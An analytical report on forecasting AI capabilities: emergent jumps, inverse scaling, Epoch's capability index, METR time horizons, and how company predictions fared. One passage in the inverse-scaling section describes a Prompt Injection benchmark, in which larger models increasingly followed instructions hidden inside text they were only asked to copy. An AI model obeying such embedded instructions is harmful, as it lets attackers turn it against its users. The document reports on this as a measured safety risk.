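Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that gives each side of the dispute something. Training starts from random weights, and two runs with the same recipe can end with different abilities. The researchers trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models formed two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful group. Suppose that a run scores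 85% if it learns the method and 5% if it doesn't:

| Chance that a run learns the method | Average score over many runs | Score of one typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 5% |
| 30% | 29% | 5% |
| 60% | 53% | 85% |
| 90% | 77% | 85% |

The average score across copies of a model rises steadily with size, but anyone who trains only one model of each size will probably see a jump. Companies are in that position with their largest models because they can't afford to train dozens of copies. The copies still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of loss.

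They found the same split in real language models. They made 80 copies of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset each copy's final layers to random values, and retrained it on news text and exam questions. With one mix of training data, some copies scored close to zero on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All the copies of a model three times as large scored at about that level or better.

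If large models behave like this, a forecast for a single training run should be a probability. For the third row of the table, a good forecast would be "a 60% chance that the model learns the method", not "a score of 53%", because no model would get that score.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears suddenly. They used Pythia, a public series of small models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. On a task that required repeating part of a sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved versions of the model. The timing of the jump varied between runs. It coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on. When the researchers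 copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, so luck may matter less for any given ability as models grow. But the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and the tasks were very simple. Luck could still matter for abilities that the leading models are only just able to learn.

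*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models that switched back and forth between behaviours during pretraining. The switching appeared even when the researchers measured probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers. Scores on ten common benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so a company that tracked only those scores would have missed it.

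The explanation that jumps come from how tests are scored is convincing for arithmetic, where giving partial credit removes the jump, but weaker for exams such as MMLU. Researchers still don't know how often real jumps happen in the largest models, because the best evidence requires training the same model many times.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Scores can also fall as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest that produced the Hindsight Neglect task. Eleven of the 99 entries won prizes. Human checkers agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time, so people found the questions easy.

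In the Memo Trap task, a model must end a famous saying with an unusual word. When told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", larger models were more likely than smaller ones to write "fonder". In another task, the prompt redefines π as 462 and the model must give its first digit. Larger models have learned common text more thoroughly, which seems to make it harder for them to follow instructions that contradict it.

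Several of these trends soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM, which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. PaLM's scores fell with model size and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. The researchers suggest that most of the tasks resemble an easier one. In one task, the model must round 93,786.33378597 to two significant digits and choose between 94,000 and 93,786.33. A small model picks at random. A medium-sized model can round to two decimal places and picks the wrong answer with high confidence, while a large enough model can distinguish significant digits from decimal places.

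Changes to the prompt helped too. With one worked example in the prompt, PaLM no longer got steadily worse with size on any of the four remaining tasks. When prompted to reason step by step, it had a nearly perfect score at every size on a logic task called Modus Tollens. But on several tasks, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest.

GPT-4 got nearly everything right on Modus Tollens but scored below chance on Memo Trap, worse than any GPT-3 model. These results, from 2023, seem to be the latest published for these tasks. Today's leading models probably do well on most of the 11 tasks, because they usually reason before they answer, which helped PaLM a great deal. The questions are public, and testing a current model on them would cost very little.

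Prompt Injection is the task most clearly relevant to safety. The model has to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions in them, and the last sentence contains an instruction, such as to list the Seven Dwarves. In every model series the researchers tested, performance improved up to about 10^21 operations of training compute and then got worse. Extending the trend from the small models would therefore have wrongly predicted that larger models would keep improving.

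McKenzie and colleagues' explanation is that small models couldn't do the task, somewhat larger ones copied the sentences correctly, and the largest began to obey the hidden order. Some models with extra training in following instructions were among the worst. The test measured loss, so part of the decline may come from models becoming more confident in their wrong answers rather than giving more of them. Post-training has changed so much that these results can't show how easily an attacker could fool a 2026 model. But they show that a useful new skill can make a model less safe, and a forecast of the skill alone wouldn't include that risk.

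There is less evidence on other safety-relevant behaviour. Among the 46 tasks, scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, changed direction, while scores on a test of gender bias and a test of recognising personal information showed no trend. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give truthful answers, only the largest of DeepMind's Gopher models, with 280 billion parameters, did better than chance, beating it by more than 20 points. The test's creators had picked questions that GPT-3 models got wrong, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary questions.

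### Patterns by kind of ability

In this table, "strong" means several research groups found the pattern. "Moderate" means there is one good study or results conflict. "Weak" means the evidence comes from a single test, from very small models, or mainly from a calculation.

| Kind of ability | Pattern as models grow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likeliest continuation of a text | Smooth improvement | Strong for the shape, though some forecasts of exact scores missed badly |
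| School science questions | Smooth in some studies, irregular in others | Moderate |
| Short coding problems | Smooth on a logarithmic measure, without the hardest problems | Moderate, from OpenAI's own report |
| Broad exams with lettered answers | Chance level, then a steady rise | Strong for older models; current scores are near the ceiling |
| Arithmetic with several digits | Sudden for whole answers, gradual for single digits | Strong; current models do it easily |
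| Long tasks in which every step must succeed | Sudden rise | Weak, mainly a calculation |
| Fixing software bugs as an agent | Base models predict the ranking but not the score | Weak, from ten models |
| Following instructions that contradict familiar text | Worse, then often better | Moderate, with no results after GPT-4 |
| Ignoring instructions hidden in a text (safety) | Better, then worse | Moderate, from several model series up to 2023 |
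| Truthfulness on misleading questions (safety) | Chance level, then a jump | Weak, from one model family |
| Avoiding social bias (safety) | Changing direction or no trend | Weak, from small models |
| Recognising personal information (safety) | No trend | Weak, from small models |

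## Checking trends in overall capability over time

Individual abilities can jump, stall or get worse, but overall capability might still rise steadily if the irregularities average out. Two public measures can test this. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. Both have followed fairly straight lines for a year or more at a time, but both sped up in 2024. Extending the index's earlier trend to June 2026 would have given a forecast roughly 20 to 30 points too low. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart.

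### How the index combines benchmarks

No benchmark is useful for long, because the first models to take it score near zero and later ones score near the maximum. Epoch AI therefore joins nearly 40 of them. On the index's common scale, each AI model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. In a simple version of the statistical model, the expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. With an invented a of 0.1 for three benchmarks, two models would score as follows:

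| Benchmark difficulty | Model at 140 | Model at 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 95% |
| 150 | 27% | 73% |
| 170 | 5% | 27% |

The older and newer models can be compared even if the older one was never run on the hardest test or the newer one was never run on the easiest. The comparison can use their scores on the middle test, or the scores of other models that were run on both the easiest and hardest tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

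In the data Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, the highest score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June. The 90% range for that score was 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to almost half a year of progress at the recent pace.

Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results or revises its method. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier data quoted above, but GPT-5.2 is ahead by 0.2 in the September data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method that gives better-justified error ranges and lets readers compare two models directly. Direct comparison is useful because overlapping ranges don't show how likely it is that one model is really ahead. The two models' errors can be linked, since both scores shift together if Epoch AI has misjudged the difficulty of a test that both took.

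### How METR measures task length

METR gives AI agents software tasks and records how long human experts need for the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The length is the human's working time, not the agent's. A simple curve for the chance of success on a task of length t is

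1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only one hour, and a company that advertises the four-hour figure is describing an agent that fails half the time.

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with new tasks and software, and most of the results fell within the old error ranges. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too short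 by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects only the long tasks would change the growth rate. For instance, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make recent horizons look too short and growth too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between task lengths of two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. As a result, the length of tasks that models can complete can grow quickly within this range and more slowly beyond it, even if the underlying rate of progress stays the same.

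The larger problem is a shortage of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon in February 2026 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66. Even if horizons double every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. The test had only 19 tasks that would take a person longer than eight hours, and many of those times were guesses. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, the test gives a fair lower bound on its ability but only a very loose upper bound.

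METR acknowledges in the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend is therefore best documented for work that a program can check, so a company that uses it to forecast progress in research or management needs separate evidence.

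### The break in 2024

The index rose about twice as fast after 2024 as before, but the exact figures depend on where the line is split:

| Analysis by Epoch AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One break, in April 2024, with data from December 2021 | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year |
| Separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with data from 2023 | About 6 points a year | About 14 points a year |

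Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the break in the first row. If the April date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. But Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and its researchers note that a method with a single break may describe a gradual acceleration poorly.

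Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the more careful test, compared eight kinds of curve in a series of hindcasts. Separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models did best overall on three of four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data show that progress sped up but not which curve it will follow next. The pair of lines also benefited from hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 knew that a second line would be needed.

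The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

How much the index sped up also depends on the spacing of its points, which is partly a convention. Task length has natural units and also sped up, though Epoch AI estimates an acceleration of only 40%, in October 2024. The two measures are not fully independent, because both rely heavily on code and mathematics tasks. Companies can train models on such tasks by checking answers automatically, so progress on other tasks may have sped up less.

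### Hindcasts across the break

The September data allow a direct test of the claim of steady progress. The table shows straight lines fitted to the scores of models that set a new record when released, extended to 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The second line is Epoch AI's own fit.

| Models in the fit | Points a year | Forecast for June 2026 | Miss | Forecast for 3 December 2026 |
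|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five record-setters, March 2023 to June 2024 | 2.3 | 133.2 | 29.3 | 134.3 |
| Ordinary models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 143.7 | 18.8 | 146.8 |
| Seven reasoning models, September 2024 to October 2025 | 12.7 | 160.1 | 2.4 | 166.2 |

The first two forecasts failed badly. The second line doesn't reach a score of 162.5 until about May 2029. The record can't fall, so the forecasts for December will be at least 28 and 16 points too low. The first line is so flat because GPT-4 was far ahead of other models when it came out, and nothing clearly beat it for a year. Using the longer history reduces the error only a little. Starting from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and adding 8 points a year gives 145 for June 2026, which is about 18 points too low.

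The third forecast used a year of reasoning models' scores to predict the next eight months to within a few points. Claims of steady progress can therefore be true for long enough to seem reliable and still fail when the method next changes. Before reasoning models arrived, the index had barely two years of data, too little for the error formula from other technologies, and the scatter of points around the line did not indicate that a change was coming.

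These hindcasts also overstate how well someone could have forecast at the time, because Epoch AI launched the index only after the break and calculated the early scores using later results. A forecaster in 2024 would have had to build the index as well as extrapolate from it.

The time horizon is harder to score. METR's older estimate was that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *Newsroom America* gives the more recent figure as four months, or eightfold. At the end of 2025 the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending both trends gives:

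| Doubling time | February 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.4 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 7.7 hours | 49 hours |

The February estimate of 12 hours was above both forecasts, but its range included both, so it couldn't show which trend was right. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By early March she expected more than 100 hours, although she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it.

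*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) offered a rival forecast in February, fitting an S-curve to METR's data and putting its turning point in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. Since the best horizon was only about five hours even in November 2025, the implied ceiling was probably below 10 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the day after the paper's date, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The estimate's wide range makes this weak evidence against the S-curve, but the steady rise of the index since then makes an early plateau less plausible.

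### Anthropic's speed-up

A second possible break in the trend occurred at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data and interviews with staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the index in METR's report, the ratio was about 1.9 when unreleased models were included. METR thinks AI systems doing research probably caused most of the acceleration.

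ABC News (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year". The lower end of METR's range would be a modest improvement, and the upper end would be faster than anything in the index's history.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in a comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate then, but it did by a similar amount in late 2025. Nobody credited AI research assistants with the first acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's acceleration, it could also have caused Anthropic's a year later. Each company would then have doubled its pace once, and there would be no reason to expect another doubling.

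Epoch AI's scores for released models allow a rough check. The figures below are slopes of lines through each company's own record-setters:

| Company | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2 | September 2024 to April 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 | November 2025 to June 2026 | 18 |

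The table supports nostalgebraist on the timing, since Anthropic's scores rose steadily through 2024. It gives less support to the idea that the two breaks were alike. OpenAI's slope rose far more than twofold when measured from GPT-4, though starting earlier would bring the ratio closer to two. Anthropic was already improving almost as fast before its break as OpenAI was after its own. The three Sonnet models' gains between June 2024 and February 2025 also show that post-training was helping Anthropic well before late 2025. Nostalgebraist could reply that the later reinforcement learning was much larger in scale.

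The public data only weakly support the break in Anthropic's own trend. Without Claude Fable 5, the slope after the break falls from 18 points a year to 14, hardly more than the slope before it. Mowshowitz, who accepts METR's conclusion, concedes that the released models alone could show a one-time jump with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation difficult. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one also fitted well. Dprkay adds that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

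Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't see it, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to dprkay, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and another favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. Anthropic's pretraining loss has also fallen somewhat faster in 2026, which reinforcement learning can't explain.

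METR's reading deserves somewhat more weight than nostalgebraist's because of METR's access, but forecasters should consider both. At METR's faster rate, Anthropic would gain about 29 points in the next year, using dprkay's figure. If the speed-up came from a single expansion of reinforcement learning whose effect is now fading, the gain might be closer to 15. If AI-assisted research is producing models that speed up research further, the gain could be well above 30. More data from Anthropic on how it divided its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in late 2025 would narrow this range more than further debate about the chart.

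### Why loss and capability part ways

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of two models with similar losses and very different abilities. Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, while Epoch AI's September data put them slightly closer, at 128.8 and 147.1. Even the smaller gap equals almost three years of progress at the pace of ordinary models. OpenAI made that gain in 11 months, largely through reinforcement learning.

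The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the index did not. The hypothesis in METR's note of 5 December, "Possible explanation for trend break discrepancies", could account for both cases. Loss reflects only the quality of the base model. According to Techkoll, the Epoch index and METR's own capability index also reflect skill at reasoning with extra tokens, because both let models use output tokens flexibly.

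Invented numbers show how this could produce a smooth index. Suppose each model is allowed 1,000 times as many tokens as a short answer needs, which is three tenfold increases:

| | Loss | Score with a short answer | Gain per tenfold increase in tokens | Score with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.90 | 128 | 1 | 131 |
| Second model | 0.90 | 128 | 6 | 146 |
| Third model | 0.78 | 140 | 7 | 161 |

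The final score rises by 15 points each time. The second model's gain comes entirely from better reasoning, while most of the third's comes from a better base model. The loss would suggest that progress differed greatly between the two years, even though the index rose steadily.

If METR's explanation is right, the break should reappear in the scores when every model has to answer briefly. Most of the gains of 2024 and 2025 should shrink, and those of 2026 should remain. If part of OpenAI's break in loss is a measurement artefact, the short-answer scores should rise only gradually. Testing this would be inexpensive and would help to distinguish between the two possibilities.

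The index stayed straight in 2026 even though OpenAI's base models improved much faster. On METR's account, this implies that something else contributed less than before. A forecaster who relies on the straight line assumes that the two sources of progress will continue to balance by coincidence, and nothing guarantees that they will.

### Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, its post *Learning to Reason with LLMs* claimed that the model's performance improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question. OpenAI supported both claims with charts of accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. Accuracy rose fairly steadily as compute increased on a logarithmic axis, but the axis had no numbers, so outsiders couldn't calculate how much a tenfold increase in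 compute would improve accuracy.

The post did give results for one way of using more compute on each question. O1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 answers. GPT-4o solved 12%. The first claim is about the compute a company uses once, in training, and the second is about the compute used for every answer. A forecast of a reasoning model's score is incomplete unless it states how much compute the model may use per question, because a company could otherwise meet its forecast by using a thousand times more.

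The best public study of the training side is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri and colleagues (2025), who used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (the processors that train AI models). They fitted an S-curve to the share of held-out problems a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute spent on it, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for A, 10,000 GPU-hours for M and 1 for B, the curve gives:

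| GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% |

The second tenfold increase adds as much as the first, and the third adds almost nothing. Extending a straight line through the first three points would give about 73% at a million hours. Pretraining loss also has a floor, but it approaches that floor so gradually that companies can plan around a nearly constant slope for years. Reinforcement learning with a fixed recipe can reach its ceiling within one or two tenfold increases.

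Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices change the highest performance a model can reach, while others mainly change how quickly it approaches that level. A method that looks best in a short training run can therefore do worse than others in a long one. In their main test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the rest. That result is useful to a company deciding whether to continue a run, but the curve was extended only to twice the training used to fit it, and was tested on problems much like those in training. It is little evidence of how well such curves would predict the performance of a leading model trained for far longer on a changing mix of tasks, or abilities that no program can check.

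Limits on spending may slow gains before scores reach any ceiling. Suppose a company raises the share of its training compute that goes to reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% in two years, while its total compute grows fivefold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total. If scores rise with the logarithm of this compute, the yearly gain from adding more of it falls by more than half.

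On similar reasoning, *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that the growth of task lengths, which it estimated at about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. Dprkay suspects that the share is already too high to double again. The index showed little sign of a slowdown by mid-August 2026, when its highest score was two points below Epoch AI's trend line and within the 90% range of 161.2–169.9. That range will be 166.2–176.4 on 1 January 2027, so if the next model to set a record comes out around then and scores below 166, it will give the forecast of a slowdown some support.

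## How companies' past predictions turned out

Each forecast in the list below came from an AI company or someone working at one, is due by December 2026, and can be checked, at least in principle. The wording of six of them comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts with verdicts on those that are due.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Miss |
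| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Miss: about 50% at Anthropic a month later |
| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), 2025 | Models can "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Hit, months early |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Hit, but too cautious |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), 2025 | AI writes most of the code for some of Meta's AI projects within 12 to 18 months | Late 2026 | Unknown: only Meta has the figures |
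| Musk, 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" in 2025 or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met by 5 December |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic's models "may" reach its next danger level | End of 2025 | Hit, by Anthropic's own judgment |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing essentially all code in 12 months | March 2026 | Miss: just over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
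| Altman, October 2025 | An automated research intern is "plausible" | September 2026 | Hit, by OpenAI's own measurements |

The last four predictions are hedged with words such as "may", which makes them hard to refute, so the firm ones are better counted separately. Of the six firm predictions, two came true, two did not, one can't be checked by outsiders, and Musk's second has less than four weeks until its deadline. A single counterexample is enough to refute "smarter than any human at anything", and METR found one in November, when models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

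Schrittwieser's forecast is the clearest example of an accurate prediction. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, although the low end of its range was 5.3 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR then found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours at the same success rate.

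OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was too modest. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, though their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Their result would already count as a very small discovery, and by November Pachocki was describing a model's mathematical results as groundbreaking.

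Some well-known cases don't meet the test for inclusion. Meta announced Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, in April 2025 while it was still in training. Meta later delayed the model but had not given a public release date. Anthropic's official forecast of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 can't be fully judged yet because that period hasn't ended. The test also excludes some probable successes. Amodei recalls predicting in about 2019 that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both happened, but his later recollection doesn't count as a dated forecast.

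### The share of code written by AI

Amodei made his forecasts about code in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

The most careful assessment of Amodei's forecast is Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which charitably interpreted the forecast as applying only to Anthropic. Just over seven months after the interview, it estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's shared codebase, though some teams had reached 90%. Redwood Research expected the whole company to take 9 to 15 months to reach 90%, two to three times as long as the middle of Amodei's range.

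The forecast was further off for the industry as a whole. When The Information asked Claude to grade it after six months, Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the forecast would be right only if the true figure were several times higher.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic calls this a conservative count because it misses some of Claude's work and because the remaining code includes some that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experiments. Amodei correctly predicted that the share would rise, but he got the date wrong, and the size of his error depends on which count is used.

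The forecast was also less informative than it sounded. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), by a blogger who had expected the prediction to fail, conceded that AI might by then be writing 90% of all new code. But much of that code would never have existed without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people wrote only a fifth of that code, they would still be writing 1.6 times the 2024 total. AI's share can therefore rise to 80% without people writing any less.

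### The research intern

In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI thought it "plausible" that it would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 (Cawley, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, 2026). On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had built one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

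The supporting evidence mostly shows how much OpenAI's staff use agents. In mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also reports rising success rates, but among successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, more than half needed a person to step in at least once. Those tasks are also shorter than the "few days" in the definition.

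That probably still describes an intern, since human interns need help too. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. But OpenAI set the target, defined it and measured the result, and Fortune (2026) attributed the success to the company's "own metrics". OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The result would be much more convincing if OpenAI published the test for it now.

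### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was the most public test of whether a much larger pretrained model would be much better. Expectations were high because GPT-4 had been a large improvement on GPT-3. Then, in late 2024, three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having difficulty developing their next models.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as its largest model yet. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) ended with a general claim: "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." But the technical document that OpenAI (2025) published the same day said that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and brought no new frontier capabilities compared with the company's reasoning models, though it improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than ten times. OpenAI later removed the "not a frontier model" statement, which critics had attacked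 because some of the company's safety commitments covered only frontier models.

Altman had warned that the model wouldn't "crush benchmarks". The table compares it with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model without reasoning at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
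| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance coding jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, with its largest gains in competition mathematics and factual knowledge. Human testers preferred its answers, though only 57% to 63% of the time. In quick experiments on an early version, METR estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes, between those of GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI also rated GPT-4.5, its largest model, a lower risk for hacking and autonomous action than its reasoning models.

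Observers disagreed about whether GPT-4.5's results fitted the scaling trend, partly because they compared it with different models. Its 71% on GPQA was an enormous gain over GPT-4, which had done only slightly better than guessing. The gain over GPT-4o was moderate, and GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini on mathematics and bug fixing at a far higher price. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of scale, because GPT-4o had the benefit of almost two years of better methods since GPT-4, and o3-mini had a different kind of training.

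Some early users thought GPT-4.5 wrote with more taste and gave better advice than any earlier model, and that the tests didn't measure this. Others saw little difference. In one informal poll that compared its answers to five prompts with an older model's, most people preferred the older model's answers on four.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and some of its coding results from small models, but its GPT-4.5 announcement compared the model with other models, not with a prediction. A forecast published in advance would have settled much of the argument. The closest public substitute was an illustration Amodei had given a month earlier, in which each tenfold increase in cost added 20 percentage points on coding tasks. GPT-4.5 scored 7 and 9 points higher than GPT-4o on the two coding tests. But Amodei's numbers were only an example, and GPT-4o's better methods had probably already produced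 part of the gain.

Scaling laws mostly predict loss rather than test scores, so GPT-4.5 is poor evidence against them. It is better evidence against the assumption that the largest pretrained model will be the most capable. A prediction based on that assumption in 2023 would have been wrong, because reinforcement learning improved reasoning with less compute.

### How outsiders did

Outside forecasters have also made large errors, and their worst early errors were in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted benchmark scores. Their median forecast for June 2022 on MATH, a set of high school competition problems, was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%.

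The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. Its superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, gave AI an average 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

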